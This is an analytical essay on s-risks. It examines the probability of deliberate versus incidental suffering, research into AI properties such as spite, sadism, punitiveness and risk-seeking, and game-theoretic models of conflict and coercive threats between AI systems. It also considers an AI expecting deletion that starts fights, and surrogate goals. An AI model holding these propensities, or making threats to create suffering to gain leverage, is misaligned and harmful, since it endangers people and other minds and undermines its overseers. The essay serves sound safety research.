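Another argument is meant for people who expect human settlement of space to do more harm than good. If humanity died out, aliens, a later species on Earth or an uncontrolled AI might settle the same region and treat its inhabitants worse. If the probability of this is *p* and the result would be *x* times as bad as human settlement, human survival would reduce the expected harm only when *p* × *x* is greater than 1. At a probability of 20%, the other settlers would have to be more than five times as bad, and nobody has evidence that could establish a figure like that.

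Althaus and Gloor urge people who work on s-risks to cooperate with those who want humanity to survive and spread, since both groups would lose by working against each other. They also think people who are unsure which moral view is right should give s-risks considerable weight, because reducing suffering matters on so many views. DiGiovanni adds that moral views disagree much more about what makes a future good than about whether severe suffering is bad. But agreement that something is bad doesn't settle how much effort it deserves, since almost every moral view also condemns killing everyone alive today.

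### Are the worst outcomes too unlikely?

Researchers who focus on worst cases assume that a fairly small set of causes accounts for much of the expected suffering, and that people today can influence some of them. They also assume that turning a terrible future into a typical one would prevent far more suffering than turning a typical future into one with none.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons to think that familiar problems such as poverty and hereditary disease won't account for most future suffering. Future people may solve these problems without help from people today, since they will probably have both the will and the technology. And even if the problems last forever, the suffering they cause is small compared with what an advanced civilisation spread across many stars could create. The assumption that most future suffering would come from a small set of causes is weaker. DiGiovanni compares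 future suffering to mental illness. If most mental illnesses have no common cause, improving mental health may require many separate treatments, and reducing future suffering could likewise require work on many separate problems.

Critics can reply that s-risks are too improbable. No s-risk has ever occurred, as far as anyone can tell, and most agents have reasons to shape the future around goals other than suffering. In the written version of his talk, Daniel suspects that people underestimate the danger because they judge probability by how easily they can recall an example. He argues that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, since they require only technology that people worried about extinction are already considering. This understates the difference, because most of the largest s-risks require software that can suffer, while an AI could kill everyone whether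 or not such software is possible.

Daniel also rejects a comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should obey religious commands because hell would be terrible enough to be worth avoiding however unlikely it is. He argues that Pascal had no good reason to take one hell more seriously than any other, whereas concern about s-risks is based on scientific theories and a good deal of knowledge about the world. He is right that this makes s-risks more than arbitrary speculation, but it doesn't establish how probable they are.

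Althaus and Gloor defend a higher estimate by pointing out that an s-risk could happen in many ways. Each may be unlikely, but only one has to happen, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one will. Suppose there are twenty independent scenarios, each with a probability of 1%. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If each has a probability of 0.01%, the chance is only about 0.2%. A long list of scenarios therefore supports a higher estimate only if the probabilities assigned to them are sound.

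How small a probability is worth acting on also depends on one's theory of rational choice. Under expected value, a harm that is half as likely but twice as large matters just as much. Some philosophers reject this when the probabilities are tiny, and consider it irrational to prioritise such harms over likelier but smaller ones. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* instead defends decision theories that give the worst cases more weight than expected utility does. These theories sometimes recommend hastening human extinction, so anyone who prioritises s-risks by giving worst cases extra weight may have to accept that conclusion too.

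### Why the intention could matter so much

Daniel warns against arguing that people should work on s-risks simply because they are the worst risks. That argument ignores how probable the risks are, how easy they are to prevent and how many people are already trying to prevent them. The same factors matter when choosing among s-risks. A sadistic superintelligence would be about as bad as anything could be, but that alone is not a reason to work on preventing one.

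A better argument for giving deliberate harm priority is that it may be a more efficient way to produce suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare sentient minds that an agent builds as tools with minds it builds specifically to be happy or miserable, and they expect minds built to be miserable to produce much more suffering for the same resources. A mind that runs a factory has to be good at that job and will suffer only as much as its design happens to involve, whereas a mind built to suffer doesn't have to do anything else. Tomasik similarly expects suffering to be denser when an AI optimises for it.

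Brauner and Grosse-Holz use this point as a reason for optimism. They think far more future agents will want to create happiness than misery, so most minds that anyone builds for the sake of their experiences should be happy. A classical utilitarian would still want to prevent the suffering of the miserable ones, but she might do more good by increasing the number of happy minds. That is not a serious alternative for someone with suffering-focused values. The efficiency argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already accept the moral premise about suffering.

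Another argument for giving deliberate harm priority is that it is neglected. In 2023 DiGiovanni wrote that preventing conflict between AI systems received little attention even compared with alignment. Conflict is only one source of deliberate harm, and claims about neglect go out of date quickly, so this is limited evidence that deliberate harm is neglected now. DiGiovanni also gives a more lasting reason to expect neglect, which is that developers in a race have little incentive to fund measures that prevent improbable disasters but don't make their systems better at profitable tasks.

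That incentive would also lead them to neglect unlikely accidents. And s-risk researchers add little by working on problems that developers would fix anyway. A chatbot that was openly cruel to customers would be bad for business, so its developer would probably fix it. The researchers have more reason to work on harmful tendencies that don't show in ordinary use.

### Rare motives and common accidents

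In 2017 Daniel took nearly the opposite view. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would build an AI with suffering as its ultimate goal, and said evil intent was only "a tiny part" of what people should worry about. He found accidents more plausible. For instance, the first sentient AI systems might be "voiceless", meaning unable to communicate in written language, and their developers might make huge numbers of them suffer without noticing.

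Part of the disagreement is over what counts as deliberate harm. Daniel's main example is an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which Matt has to persuade Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, to run someone's smart home. She refuses, so he speeds up her experience of time until she has spent months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel uses the story to show that severe suffering doesn't require evil intent, because Matt only wants her to obey. But Matt's plan works only because the confinement is unbearable, and suffering that an agent's plan depends on is deliberate. Daniel also treats conflict as a separate route to s-risks, while Baumann's typology counts threats of suffering as agential. If deliberate harm includes threats and coercion, it is a much larger category than the one Daniel dismissed.

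DiGiovanni agrees that any given agent is unlikely to have causing suffering as a goal. But the rarity of sadists is not a good measure of how rare deliberate harm is, because only indiscriminate cruelty is rare. Many people feel that those who break basic moral rules deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them. This attitude has appeared throughout history, so DiGiovanni thinks it could well persist.

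Nevertheless, suffering could arise by accident in more ways than by design. Althaus and Gloor point out that an indifferent AI would cause vast suffering if just one useful process happened to involve it. Historical evidence also favours the case for focusing on accidents. Factory farming, the usual model for an s-risk, exists because people want cheap meat. But no agent in history has had both the wish to maximise suffering and the technology to do it on a cosmic scale, so we can't tell from history how much suffering such an agent would cause. Althaus and Gloor admit that accidents could also create happy minds, and anyone who thinks happiness can offset suffering should subtract that happiness from the total for accidental suffering.

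S-risks may also have causes that nobody has imagined. Baumann compares people trying to foresee s-risks to medieval scholars, who could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb. He warns that a vivid scenario can seem more representative than it is, and leaves open which type of s-risk accounts for the most expected suffering. Unknown causes aren't necessarily a reason to prioritise incidental s-risks, since future agents may have unforeseen reasons to cause harm on purpose. But because of them, a project aimed at one known motive might address only a small part of the problem.

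### A calculation with invented numbers

A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. It multiplies the probability of a scenario by the share of available resources that goes into the processes causing the suffering, and by the intensity of the suffering, meaning how much suffering each unit of resources produces. The inputs here are invented.

| Scenario | Probability | Share of resources | Intensity | Expected suffering |
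|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental | 10% | 1% | 1 | 0.001 |
| Deliberate, high intensity | 0.1% | 50% | 10 | 0.005 |
| Deliberate, low intensity | 0.1% | 50% | 1 | 0.0005 |

The incidental scenario is a hundred times as likely as either deliberate one. If deliberate suffering is ten times as intense as incidental suffering, the deliberate scenario still produces five times as much expected suffering. If the two kinds are equally intense, it produces half as much. Expected suffering is equal when deliberate suffering is twice as intense.

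The other inputs matter just as much. Half of all resources might be reasonable for an AI that wants suffering for its own sake, but an extorter would probably use far less. If it spent only 1% of its resources on carrying out a threat, the expected suffering at intensity 10 would fall to 0.0001, a tenth of the incidental figure. If the share stayed at 50% and the intensity at 10, the probability of the deliberate scenario could fall to one in 5,000 before its expected suffering matched the incidental figure.

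The choice of what to work on also depends on how much of the expected suffering the work could prevent. Suppose the same effort could remove 1% of the expected suffering in the high-intensity deliberate scenario or 10% in the incidental one. It would prevent 0.00005 units in the first and 0.0001 in the second, so the incidental scenario would be the better target despite its lower total.

Nobody can currently estimate any of the three inputs well enough to settle the ranking. Experiments on AI systems may eventually provide some evidence about how often training produces harmful motives, but the probability of an s-risk also depends on whether a system with such motives ever gains enough power to act on them. The share of resources depends on the system's goals and on who can resist it. Intensity is even harder to estimate, because the ranking depends on how much more a mind would suffer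 if somebody had designed it to suffer, and no such mind exists to examine. If the victims are digital, whether software can suffer at all doesn't change the ranking, because it affects every row of the table in the same way.

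## What makes a property of an AI system s-risk conducive

Researchers can look for properties that would make an s-risk more likely, even though nobody can test a future AI system for the s-risk itself. Taylor calls a property s-risk conducive if it would make a transformative AI system more likely to contribute to s-risk "by initiating or escalating conflict". Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Conflict was CLR's main concern at the time. CLR has since dropped the restriction to conflict, so the term now covers properties that raise the risk in any way.

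The definition compares a system that has the property with an otherwise identical system that doesn't. It sets no minimum size for the difference, so taken literally it covers almost anything that makes an AI powerful, including general intelligence. Taylor narrows the search to properties that "robustly" raise the risk, but doesn't define "robustly".

### Capabilities, missing capabilities and propensities

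Dangerous capabilities make a system better able to cause an s-risk, directly or indirectly. Taylor's examples are autonomy and the ability to take part in large-scale conflict. She planned no tests for these because other groups were already building them. One such group, METR, has a set of tasks that test autonomous replication and adaptation, which is a model's ability to get resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles without human help. Taylor thinks a system that failed these tasks probably couldn't enter a conflict that its creators didn't want.

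A missing capability can be just as harmful. Two AI systems negotiating over a resource may fight even when some division would leave both better off, because they can't find that division or can't agree on it. Another capability Taylor includes is designing and using bargaining safeguards such as surrogate goals, which are harmless extra goals that an agent adopts so that others threaten those goals instead of what it values. A more capable system is safer in these respects, so progress in AI could both raise and lower the risk. A single skill might do both, since predicting what a rival will accept helps a system make fair offers and effective threats. Taylor asks whether developers could improve the cooperative skills without improving the ones that help a system escalate a conflict.

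Propensities are what a system tends to do with its abilities. Taylor's examples are making large threats, escalating conflicts, and carrying out or recommending large punishments. Developers might use further training to remove a dangerous skill from a model, restrict its use until the system is aligned, or teach a missing skill, but Taylor hopes for only fairly coarse control over propensities in a misaligned system.

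### How to tell whether a system has a goal

Taylor treats goals and preferences as a kind of propensity. She counts a system as having a goal if it chooses actions it believes will make some consequence more likely, and does so across a wide range of contexts, including out-of-distribution ones. Applying this test doesn't require any claim about what the system feels.

Suppose developers train a model on a game in which a red button lowers the other player's score, and the model learns to press it. The model may have learned a habit of pressing red or a preference for the other player to lose. To find out which, a researcher could swap the functions of the red and blue buttons and tell the model. A model with only the habit would keep pressing red, while a model with the preference would switch to blue. If the researcher falsely claimed to have swapped them, the model with the preference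 would still press blue and fail to lower the other player's score, because it acts on what it believes. The researcher would then need to look for the same pattern in settings unlike the game, such as a negotiation over a contract.

Even then, the model might lower its opponent's score only because doing so usually helps it win. Taylor's test doesn't distinguish wanting something for its own sake from wanting it as a means, unless the system gains nothing from the harm in some of the contexts. A researcher looking for spite would need situations where hurting the other player leaves the model worse off and brings no later advantage. It is also unclear how many contexts count as a wide range, or what to conclude about a model that acts spitefully in 60% of them.

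Taylor isn't sure that goals are the right way to describe powerful AI systems, since they may not choose each action by its expected consequences. She suggests looking for harmful properties under other models of how they make decisions. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, raise nearly the opposite problem, that a perfectly rational AI's goals, beliefs and method of choosing would determine everything it did, leaving no separate propensity to escalate that anyone could train away. Intense training might also produce certain propensities in every powerful system because they are useful for almost any goal. Since nobody knows which description will fit, it makes sense to study both goals and propensities.

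### How the concept widened

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was working on s-risk conducive properties before they had that name. In 2022 it started evaluating ways to prevent conflict-seeking preferences in AI and developing methods for evaluating what it called "conflict-relevant properties". In CLR's review of 2023, Jesse Clifton wrote of "spite or other conflict-conducive properties" and made an empirical research agenda a priority for the following quarter. Taylor's plan followed, and CLR's *Research* page now labels that plan "Superseded".

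Taylor had thought new considerations would probably lead to a major change of direction within a few years. She was more confident that the work would build CLR's skills than that it would directly reduce s-risk.

In February 2025, Taylor and Cook described three candidates for CLR's next empirical agenda: personas, which are bundles of correlated propensities that a language model can express; how models behave in long interactions with each other; and how AI could help with research on strategy. They expected work on personas, including attitudes to risk and to acquiring resources, to help explain the propensities most likely to contribute directly to s-risks. CLR also wanted the work to build its reputation and its ties with AI companies, so the choice depended partly on what outsiders would find useful and is only weak evidence about which properties are most dangerous.

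The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) chose to focus on personas. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes malicious personas as an alignment failure that is especially concerning from an s-risk perspective. CLR's researchers had also begun unpublished work on training conditions that might make a model spiteful.

*Model Persona Research Agenda*, by Warncke at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), still uses the term "s-risk conducive property" (SRCP) but extends it to motives for creating suffering outside conflict, which puts more emphasis on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. CLR lists the agenda under 2026, but much of the text appeared in *A Case for Model Persona Research* in December 2025. CLR is still interested in measuring such properties, but its main aim is now to understand how they emerge and to steer that process. It explains that nobody has access to the future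 systems it worries about and that no single path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely, so it prefers research that could teach something useful in many different scenarios.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since shifted its focus again. Its publications in the first half of 2026 were mostly about selective generalization, which means getting a model to carry over some of the traits it learns in training but not others. In its *Summer Update 2026*, CLR announced that it would concentrate specifically on malevolent personas and share an updated agenda soon.

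The concept has broadened since 2024, although CLR's experiments under it cover a narrower range of properties. Sadism fits the current concept much better than Taylor's wording, because a sadistic AI with no rivals could create vast suffering without starting or escalating any conflict. The missing capabilities that Taylor listed, however, have little place in the persona research. CLR deals with some of them in a separate programme on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to agents' bargaining strategies that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies.

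### Misalignment, dangerous capabilities and risk factors

An aligned system can have an SRCP, such as the lack of a skill that would prevent conflict. Suppose a company's AI is trying to do exactly what the company wants but is bad at judging how far a rival will go. It makes a threat it expects to work, the rival retaliates, and the two companies end up in a fight that neither wanted.

A misaligned system can also lack most SRCPs, for instance if it avoids fights, makes no threats and keeps its agreements. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) would prefer misaligned AI systems to be cooperative and to have no interest in settling space. Malicious or not, an AI that stays on Earth has far less room to create suffering on an astronomical scale, so a drive to expand would fit the broad definition of an SRCP, though CLR does not list it as one.

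Taylor thinks technical work on SRCPs would make the most difference in systems that would not otherwise be fully intent-aligned, because outside researchers would add little in the case of fully aligned ones. If the operator of a fully aligned system doesn't want an SRCP, the system will probably be motivated to remove it. If the operator does want it, the operator will probably refuse to let anyone else remove it.

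This argument is more convincing for a cruel tendency than for a missing skill. An AI that bargains badly may not know it, and it could make a threat it can't take back before anyone notices the problem. In 2022 CLR researchers examined the related claim that advanced AI systems might not avoid conflict even when it is bad by their own standards. Work on the missing skills could therefore still help aligned systems, at least early on.

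S-risk conducive properties (SRCPs) overlap with the dangerous capabilities that other safety researchers test for, but many of those capabilities matter much more for extinction than for s-risk. For example, a virus designed by a model could kill everyone without causing suffering on a cosmic scale. SRCPs also include propensities, which capability tests don't measure.

In *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann (2019) instead borrows the term "risk factor" from disaster prevention, where it means something that makes disasters more likely or worse without causing any particular one. Bad governance, for example, can hamper the response to a disaster that would have happened anyway. Baumann's risk factors include advanced technology, a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, inadequate security and law enforcement, and polarised or diverging values. He also considers combinations of them.

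Political polarisation is a feature of a society, whereas an s-risk conducive property (SRCP) is a feature of an AI system. A rough test is to imagine moving an exact copy of the system to another society. Any tendency to escalate would move with it, but the polarisation would not. Both can matter in the same disaster, because an AI that is quick to escalate does more damage where hostile groups control powerful weapons and nobody enforces the law.

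### Which properties raise the risk robustly?

On a natural reading, a property robustly raises s-risk if it does so in most plausible circumstances, regardless of the system's other properties. Few properties do this alone, and Taylor allows for this by inviting arguments about a "conjunction of properties".

Autonomy is s-risk conducive only in combination with other properties. It gives a system no reason to create suffering, but an AI could hardly cause an s-risk against its developers' wishes without it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one powerful system in 1,000 is spiteful, and autonomy raises the chance that a spiteful system causes an s-risk from 1% to 21%. If autonomy makes no difference in the other 999, it raises the average risk by 0.02 percentage points. But autonomous systems without spite might also stop others from causing s-risks. If that lowered the risk by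 0.03 percentage points for each of them, autonomy would reduce the average risk.

Taylor uses "risk tolerance" to mean indifference to how much a system's eventual share of resources might vary, and "risk-seeking" to mean a preference for more variation. A fight usually has a less certain outcome than a settlement, so she expects systems with either attitude to be more willing to fight. But a system that is merely indifferent to variation still has reason to avoid a fight in which it expects to lose more than it gains. A war between AI systems is also an s-risk only if it involves suffering on a vast scale, so risk tolerance leads to an s-risk only if there is a conflict and someone is willing to create suffering in the course of it.

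Willingness to punish is harder to judge, because some punishment is useful. Taylor says researchers must distinguish punitiveness, which involves disproportionately large punishments, from desirable behaviour such as enforcing norms or deterring wrongdoing. The size of a punishment isn't enough to tell them apart. If cheats are caught only one time in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times their gain for cheating to leave them worse off on average. A better sign of punitiveness is that a system still chooses the huge penalty when every cheat is certain to be caught, or when there is nobody left to deter. Such a system would be dangerous even without other malicious traits if it had power over people or other minds it thought had done wrong.

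Developers have good reason to make a system resist exploitation. An AI negotiator that gave in to every threat would be of little use to its owner and would encourage more threats. Taylor doesn't list this resistance as an SRCP, but she asks under what conditions training for it would make a model more punitive. Resistance to exploitation is a concern mainly because a model trained to refuse bad deals might also learn to hurt anyone who offers one.

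Concern for honour could make an AI more or less prone to destructive conflict. Rivals could more easily make peace with an AI that thought it dishonourable to break a promise, since they could rely on the agreement. But if the AI thought it dishonourable to back down, it might prefer a ruinous fight to a small concession. Some human codes of honour have demanded both keeping promises and refusing to back down, so a researcher who found that an AI cared about its honour would still have to find out what it considered dishonourable.

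Fanaticism is more plausibly s-risk conducive on its own, because it already combines several properties. Fanatics typically refuse to compromise, hate outsiders and want excessive punishment for their enemies. Some believe that God or history is on their side, so even the prospect of death may not restrain them. Moral principles do not necessarily prevent this. The essay *What is malevolence* warns that dark personality traits in humans are compatible with moral convictions. The content of the conviction still matters, because an AI absolutely committed to never causing suffering would be just as uncompromising but less likely to cause an s-risk itself.

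Whether an AI has little to lose depends partly on its circumstances. An AI that expects its developers to delete it tomorrow risks little by starting a fight today. If they credibly promised to keep it running, it would have more to lose, even with the same goals. A copy moved to another society might not have the property, so having little to lose falls somewhere between an SRCP and one of Baumann's risk factors. It removes a reason for restraint but doesn't give the AI a reason to cause suffering, so it is dangerous only in a system that has some other motive for conflict or cruelty.

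Sadism comes closest of the candidate properties to raising s-risk by itself, because it gives a system a motive to create suffering in peace as well as in war, and the system would need only power to act on it. Spite is a little less clear, since a system willing to accept some loss to frustrate others might deter them from bullying it. CLR's shift towards malicious traits makes sense given that a motive to cause suffering would be dangerous in more situations than a willingness to take risks. But this comparison covers only what such traits would do if a powerful AI had them, not how likely they are to arise.

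### The missing list and threshold

Researchers have not agreed on a list of SRCPs. Taylor calls hers "potential categories" and suggests searching for new ones. CLR's persona agenda names sadism and spitefulness, but leaves the list open by including "generally traits that motivate an agent to create harm". Most of the named traits are human vices. Warncke and colleagues acknowledge that superintelligent AI may have personas that human intuition can't make sense of, in which case a list of human vices could miss important traits. They doubt this would make the persona approach useless, and expect it to work best in the near future, while AI personas still resemble human ones. A commenter on their post argued that a language model's training text contains too many personas to study them all, so researchers first need to know which ones affect the model's behaviour, when, and how strongly.

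There is no agreed threshold either. *What is malevolence* describes human malevolence as a continuum, and a model's punitiveness or appetite for risk is probably also a matter of degree. Researchers would need to know how the risk changes as a trait gets stronger to choose a threshold, and they have no past cases to check against because no s-risk has ever occurred. The right threshold would also depend on the system's other properties. A degree of punitiveness that does little harm in a chatbot with no power to act could be far too much in an AI that runs prisons or commands weapons.

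## How these properties turn disputes between AI systems into destructive conflict

Most of the properties on Taylor's list cause harm through conflict, so their importance depends on why capable agents would get into one. War leaves even the winner with losses, so two agents that expect to fight could both gain by agreeing on a division in advance and keeping what the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what prevents rational states from reaching such an agreement. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks the same about AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems with broadly human abilities or better). He calls a conflict costly if everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome. His essay is part of a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make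 a difference?*, which sets out what has to be true for such work to help.

### Why a settlement usually exists

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have to divide 100 units of computing power. If they fight, the war destroys 40 units, and each has an even chance of taking the other 60, so fighting is worth an average of 30 units to each. An agent that cares only about its own expected share will accept any settlement that gives it at least 30, so A's share can be anywhere from 30 to 70. This bargaining range is 40 units wide, the same amount the war would destroy. Fearon uses nearly the same numbers in an example where two players can either split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it.

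In his general version, A wins a war with probability *p*, and the war costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B, measured as fractions of the stakes. Both sides then do at least as well by settling as by fighting if A's share is between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. A and B both expect to gain 30 units from fighting, but a settlement in this range would give each of them at least as much. Their expected gains therefore don't explain a war unless we also know why they failed to reach such a settlement.

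### Secrets and bluffs

The range disappears if both sides are too confident. An agent with a 90% chance of victory expects 54 units from a war, so no division of 100 units could satisfy both A and B if each believed it had that chance. They can't both be right, and Fearon points out that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't.

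Russia and Japan were in this position before their war of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But it couldn't use this knowledge to win concessions, because Russia had no reason to believe claims alone, and a convincing account of the Japanese war plan would have helped Russia defeat it. An AI system that relied on an undisclosed flaw in its rival's software would face the same difficulty, since proving the flaw existed would let the rival repair it.

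War can break out even if nobody is overconfident. Suppose A makes one final demand, which B must accept or fight. A knows there is a 20% chance that B has a hidden advantage, which would let B win three wars out of four. An ordinary B will settle for 30 units, but a B with the advantage expects 45 from a war and won't take less. A can avoid war by demanding 55, which either type of B will accept. If A demands 70 instead, an ordinary B will still accept, but a B with the advantage will fight, and that war is worth only 15 units to A. On average A gets 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 15 = 59 units, so it does better by making the larger demand and accepting a 20% risk of war. The larger demand is better for A as long as the chance of a hidden advantage is below 15/55, or about 27%.

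B can't avert this war by announcing its advantage, because a B without that advantage would say the same thing to get a better offer. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Such warnings had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its warnings more believable by doing something a bluffer wouldn't dare do, such as mobilising its troops, but this also brings war closer.

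*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a model like Fearon's to a war between people and AGI. It argues that information failures are especially likely in such a war, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and people and AI systems analyse information differently. Differences in analysis might be less of a problem between two AI systems, but they would still have to measure and interpret each other, and it isn't known how much better than people they would be at that.

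### Promises that nobody can enforce

Agents that know everything relevant about each other may still fight if they can't rely on each other's promises. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

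In the example with 100 units, suppose whoever attacks first wins with probability *w*. A surprise attack is then worth 60*w* units, and an agent will keep the peace only if its share is at least that large. Both agents can have that much only if 120*w* is at most 100, so peace is possible only when *w* is about 83% or less. If the attacker wins 90% of the time, no division will keep the peace, even though both agents would prefer an even split to an ordinary war. Fearon doubts that this problem has caused many wars on its own, since even in 1914 leaders didn't reason in quite this way. He thinks that, more often, a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range and so makes other problems harder to solve.

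Shifts in power create a similar problem. Suppose A is now B's equal but will soon have a 90% chance of winning a war. B expects 30 units from fighting today, but if it waits, A will be able to push it down to 6. A would willingly promise B 40 units, since that would leave A with 60, twice what it expects from a war now. But nothing stops A from breaking the promise once it is stronger, so B attacks. B may do this without expecting A to attack later, because it fears the peace terms it would be forced to accept. Fearon notes that a rising state may therefore have reason to give away some of the sources of its new strength. An AI system due for a major upgrade next month would be a rising power, and *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* also lists power shifts among the reasons people and AI systems might fail to strike credible bargains.

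Fearon's third possible cause is that the stakes can't be divided, as when two princes claim one throne. He finds this less convincing, because the parties can usually add a side payment, bring in another issue or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid a war. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Suppose the 100 units in the example come as a single block. A coin toss is then worth 50 units to each agent, which is better than the 30 each expects from a war. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and could still expect 30 units from fighting, so the toss settles the dispute only if something makes the loser accept the result.

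### What spite and risk-seeking add

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* explains that spite can make conflict more appealing. A spiteful agent minds the destruction of resources less if its rival loses them too, and it values victory more because the rival ends up with less.

Suppose each agent values an outcome at its own share minus *s* times the other's, where *s* measures its spite. A settlement that gives it *x* units is then worth *x* − *s*(100 − *x*), and a war is worth 30 − 30*s*. The smallest share it will accept is (30 + 70*s*)/(1 + *s*), so the bargaining range is 40(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*) units wide. The range shrinks from 40 units at *s* = 0 to 13.3 at *s* = 0.5. At *s* = 1 its width is zero, because only an even split remains and both agents consider it no better than war. If *s* is above 1, they prefer war to any division. Clifton treats this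 case separately because the war is wasteful by human standards but not by the agents' own.

Spite has a weaker effect when only one side is spiteful. If A has an *s* of 0.5 and B is self-interested, A's share can be anywhere from 43.3 to 70. The range never closes completely, however spiteful A becomes.

A preference for risk also narrows the range. If both agents value *x* units at *x*², a war is worth half of 60², or 1,800, which is the value of a certain share of √1,800, or 42.4 units. The agents would rather toss a coin for all 100 units than accept any fixed division within the range, but the loser of the toss could still turn to war. Fearon assumes that states aren't risk-seeking. He compares risk-seeking leaders to compulsive gamblers and doubts that there have been many, though he suggests Hitler as a possible example. His assumption may not hold for AI systems, whose attitude to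 risk will depend on how people train them.

Below *s* = 1, spite doesn't cause a war by itself. Two agents with an *s* of 0.5 would both still prefer an even split to war, and could agree on one if they knew each other's strength and could trust each other's promises. Spite is dangerous because it makes them more reckless when they are uncertain. The last column of the table gives the highest risk of war at which A would still make the aggressive final demand rather than the safe one.

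| Attitude of both agents | Smallest acceptable share | Width of the range | Risk of war A will run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 30 | 40 | 27% |
| Risk-seeking (*x*²) | 42.4 | 15.1 | 42% |
| Spiteful, *s* = 0.5 | 43.3 | 13.3 | 53% |
| Spiteful, *s* = 1 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

Spite also makes surprise attacks harder to rule out. With an *s* of 0.5 on both sides, an even split is no longer safe once the attacker wins more than 61% of the time, compared with 83% for self-interested agents. The exact figures depend on the example, but the direction is consistent with the Center on Long-Term Risk's account, in which conflict results from an agent trading risk against reward when it isn't sure how its opponent will bargain. The Center adds that spite might prevent aligned AI systems from forming alliances that could deter misaligned ones.

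### How a threat to create suffering works

The war would cause suffering if the fighting produced it as a by-product or if one side used it as a weapon. The example so far includes neither, since the 40 units that the war destroys could be empty data centres.

Suppose AI system A cares about suffering and AI system B doesn't. B demands 20 units more than A planned to give, and threatens to create a huge number of suffering minds if A refuses. Carrying out the threat would use up 5 units of B's computing power and be as bad for A as losing 100 units. A does better by giving in if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that B will carry out the threat. B has this leverage only because A cares about suffering, so a compassionate AI is a better target than an indifferent one. An AI that represents compassionate people is a target for the same reason.

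A larger threat can work even if it is less credible. If B threatened a harm that A valued at only 25 units, A would have to be more than 80% sure that B meant it before giving in. A tendency to make large threats, which Taylor lists among the SRCPs, could therefore be dangerous even in an AI whose threats are rarely believed.

If A refuses, B loses 5 units by carrying out the threat and gains nothing in this dispute. A will expect B to back down unless B has bound itself in advance, for instance by building a subordinate AI that will create the minds automatically. If B binds itself, it gains 20 units when A gives in and loses 5 when A refuses, so binding itself is worthwhile if A's chance of giving in is above 20%. B could therefore have good reason to commit itself to a threat that it expects to fail three times out of four. Each time the threat failed, the minds would come into existence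 and suffer.

A may also have committed never to give in, hoping that nobody would then threaten it. If B doesn't learn of this in time, or doesn't believe it, the two commitments produce the outcome both agents wanted to avoid. B might also carry out a threat to protect its reputation. Fearon mentions that people sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way, and that small nations have fought wars they expected to lose so that others would think them hard to subdue. A vengeful agent doesn't need a reputation to protect or a prior commitment to make its threat credible. If it would give up more than 5 units for the satisfaction of punishing A, it will carry out the threat.

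### Finding a settlement

Taylor's list of beneficial capabilities includes the ability to find settlements that benefit everyone. A dispute over many issues may have good solutions that aren't obvious. If A cares mostly about energy and B mostly about data, a skilled negotiator could find a trade that gives both more than an even split of everything would. Taylor suggests testing this ability in *Welfare Diplomacy*, a setting based on a board game about alliances and war.

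Agreeing on one solution may be harder than finding several. In the example, A and B would each like 70 units. Theorists have proposed rules for choosing a point within the range. John Nash's rule maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get from a deal. Both rules choose 50–50 here, but they can differ when the two sides aren't alike, and each side will tend to favour whichever rule gives it more. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that even advanced AI systems might fail to agree on what is fair. Negotiating skill also does little to address the other causes of war, such as secrets that one side can't safely reveal.

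### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are meant to make threats harmless when they are carried out, not to prevent them. Suppose A changes its goals, or those of the successor that will bargain for it, to add a dislike of some harmless event, such as someone filling a data centre with copies of one meaningless number. B can now demand 20 units and threaten to fill a data centre with the number. A gives in exactly as often as it would to a threat of torment, so B loses nothing by making the new threat instead. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, no suffering results.

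B still needs a reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead. DiGiovanni's solution is for A to be slightly more sensitive to threats against that goal. If B would lose 5 units by tormenting minds, A could respond in the same way when B threatens only the number and would lose 4.9 units by following through. B might worry that A is faking its new goal, so A could compensate B for that risk by responding just as readily when B would lose only 4 units. But if A is too generous, threatening it becomes more attractive. And if A secretly cares less about the number than it claims, B may find out and go back to threatening what A really values.

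DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other commitments about how it will bargain. An agent that knows all future threats will be harmless has less to lose if negotiations fail, so it may start demanding more. Its opponents will expect this and have less reason to go along with the arrangement. If the agent adopts the surrogate goal first, the successor that sets the demands will care about the threats, because they are aimed at something it dislikes.

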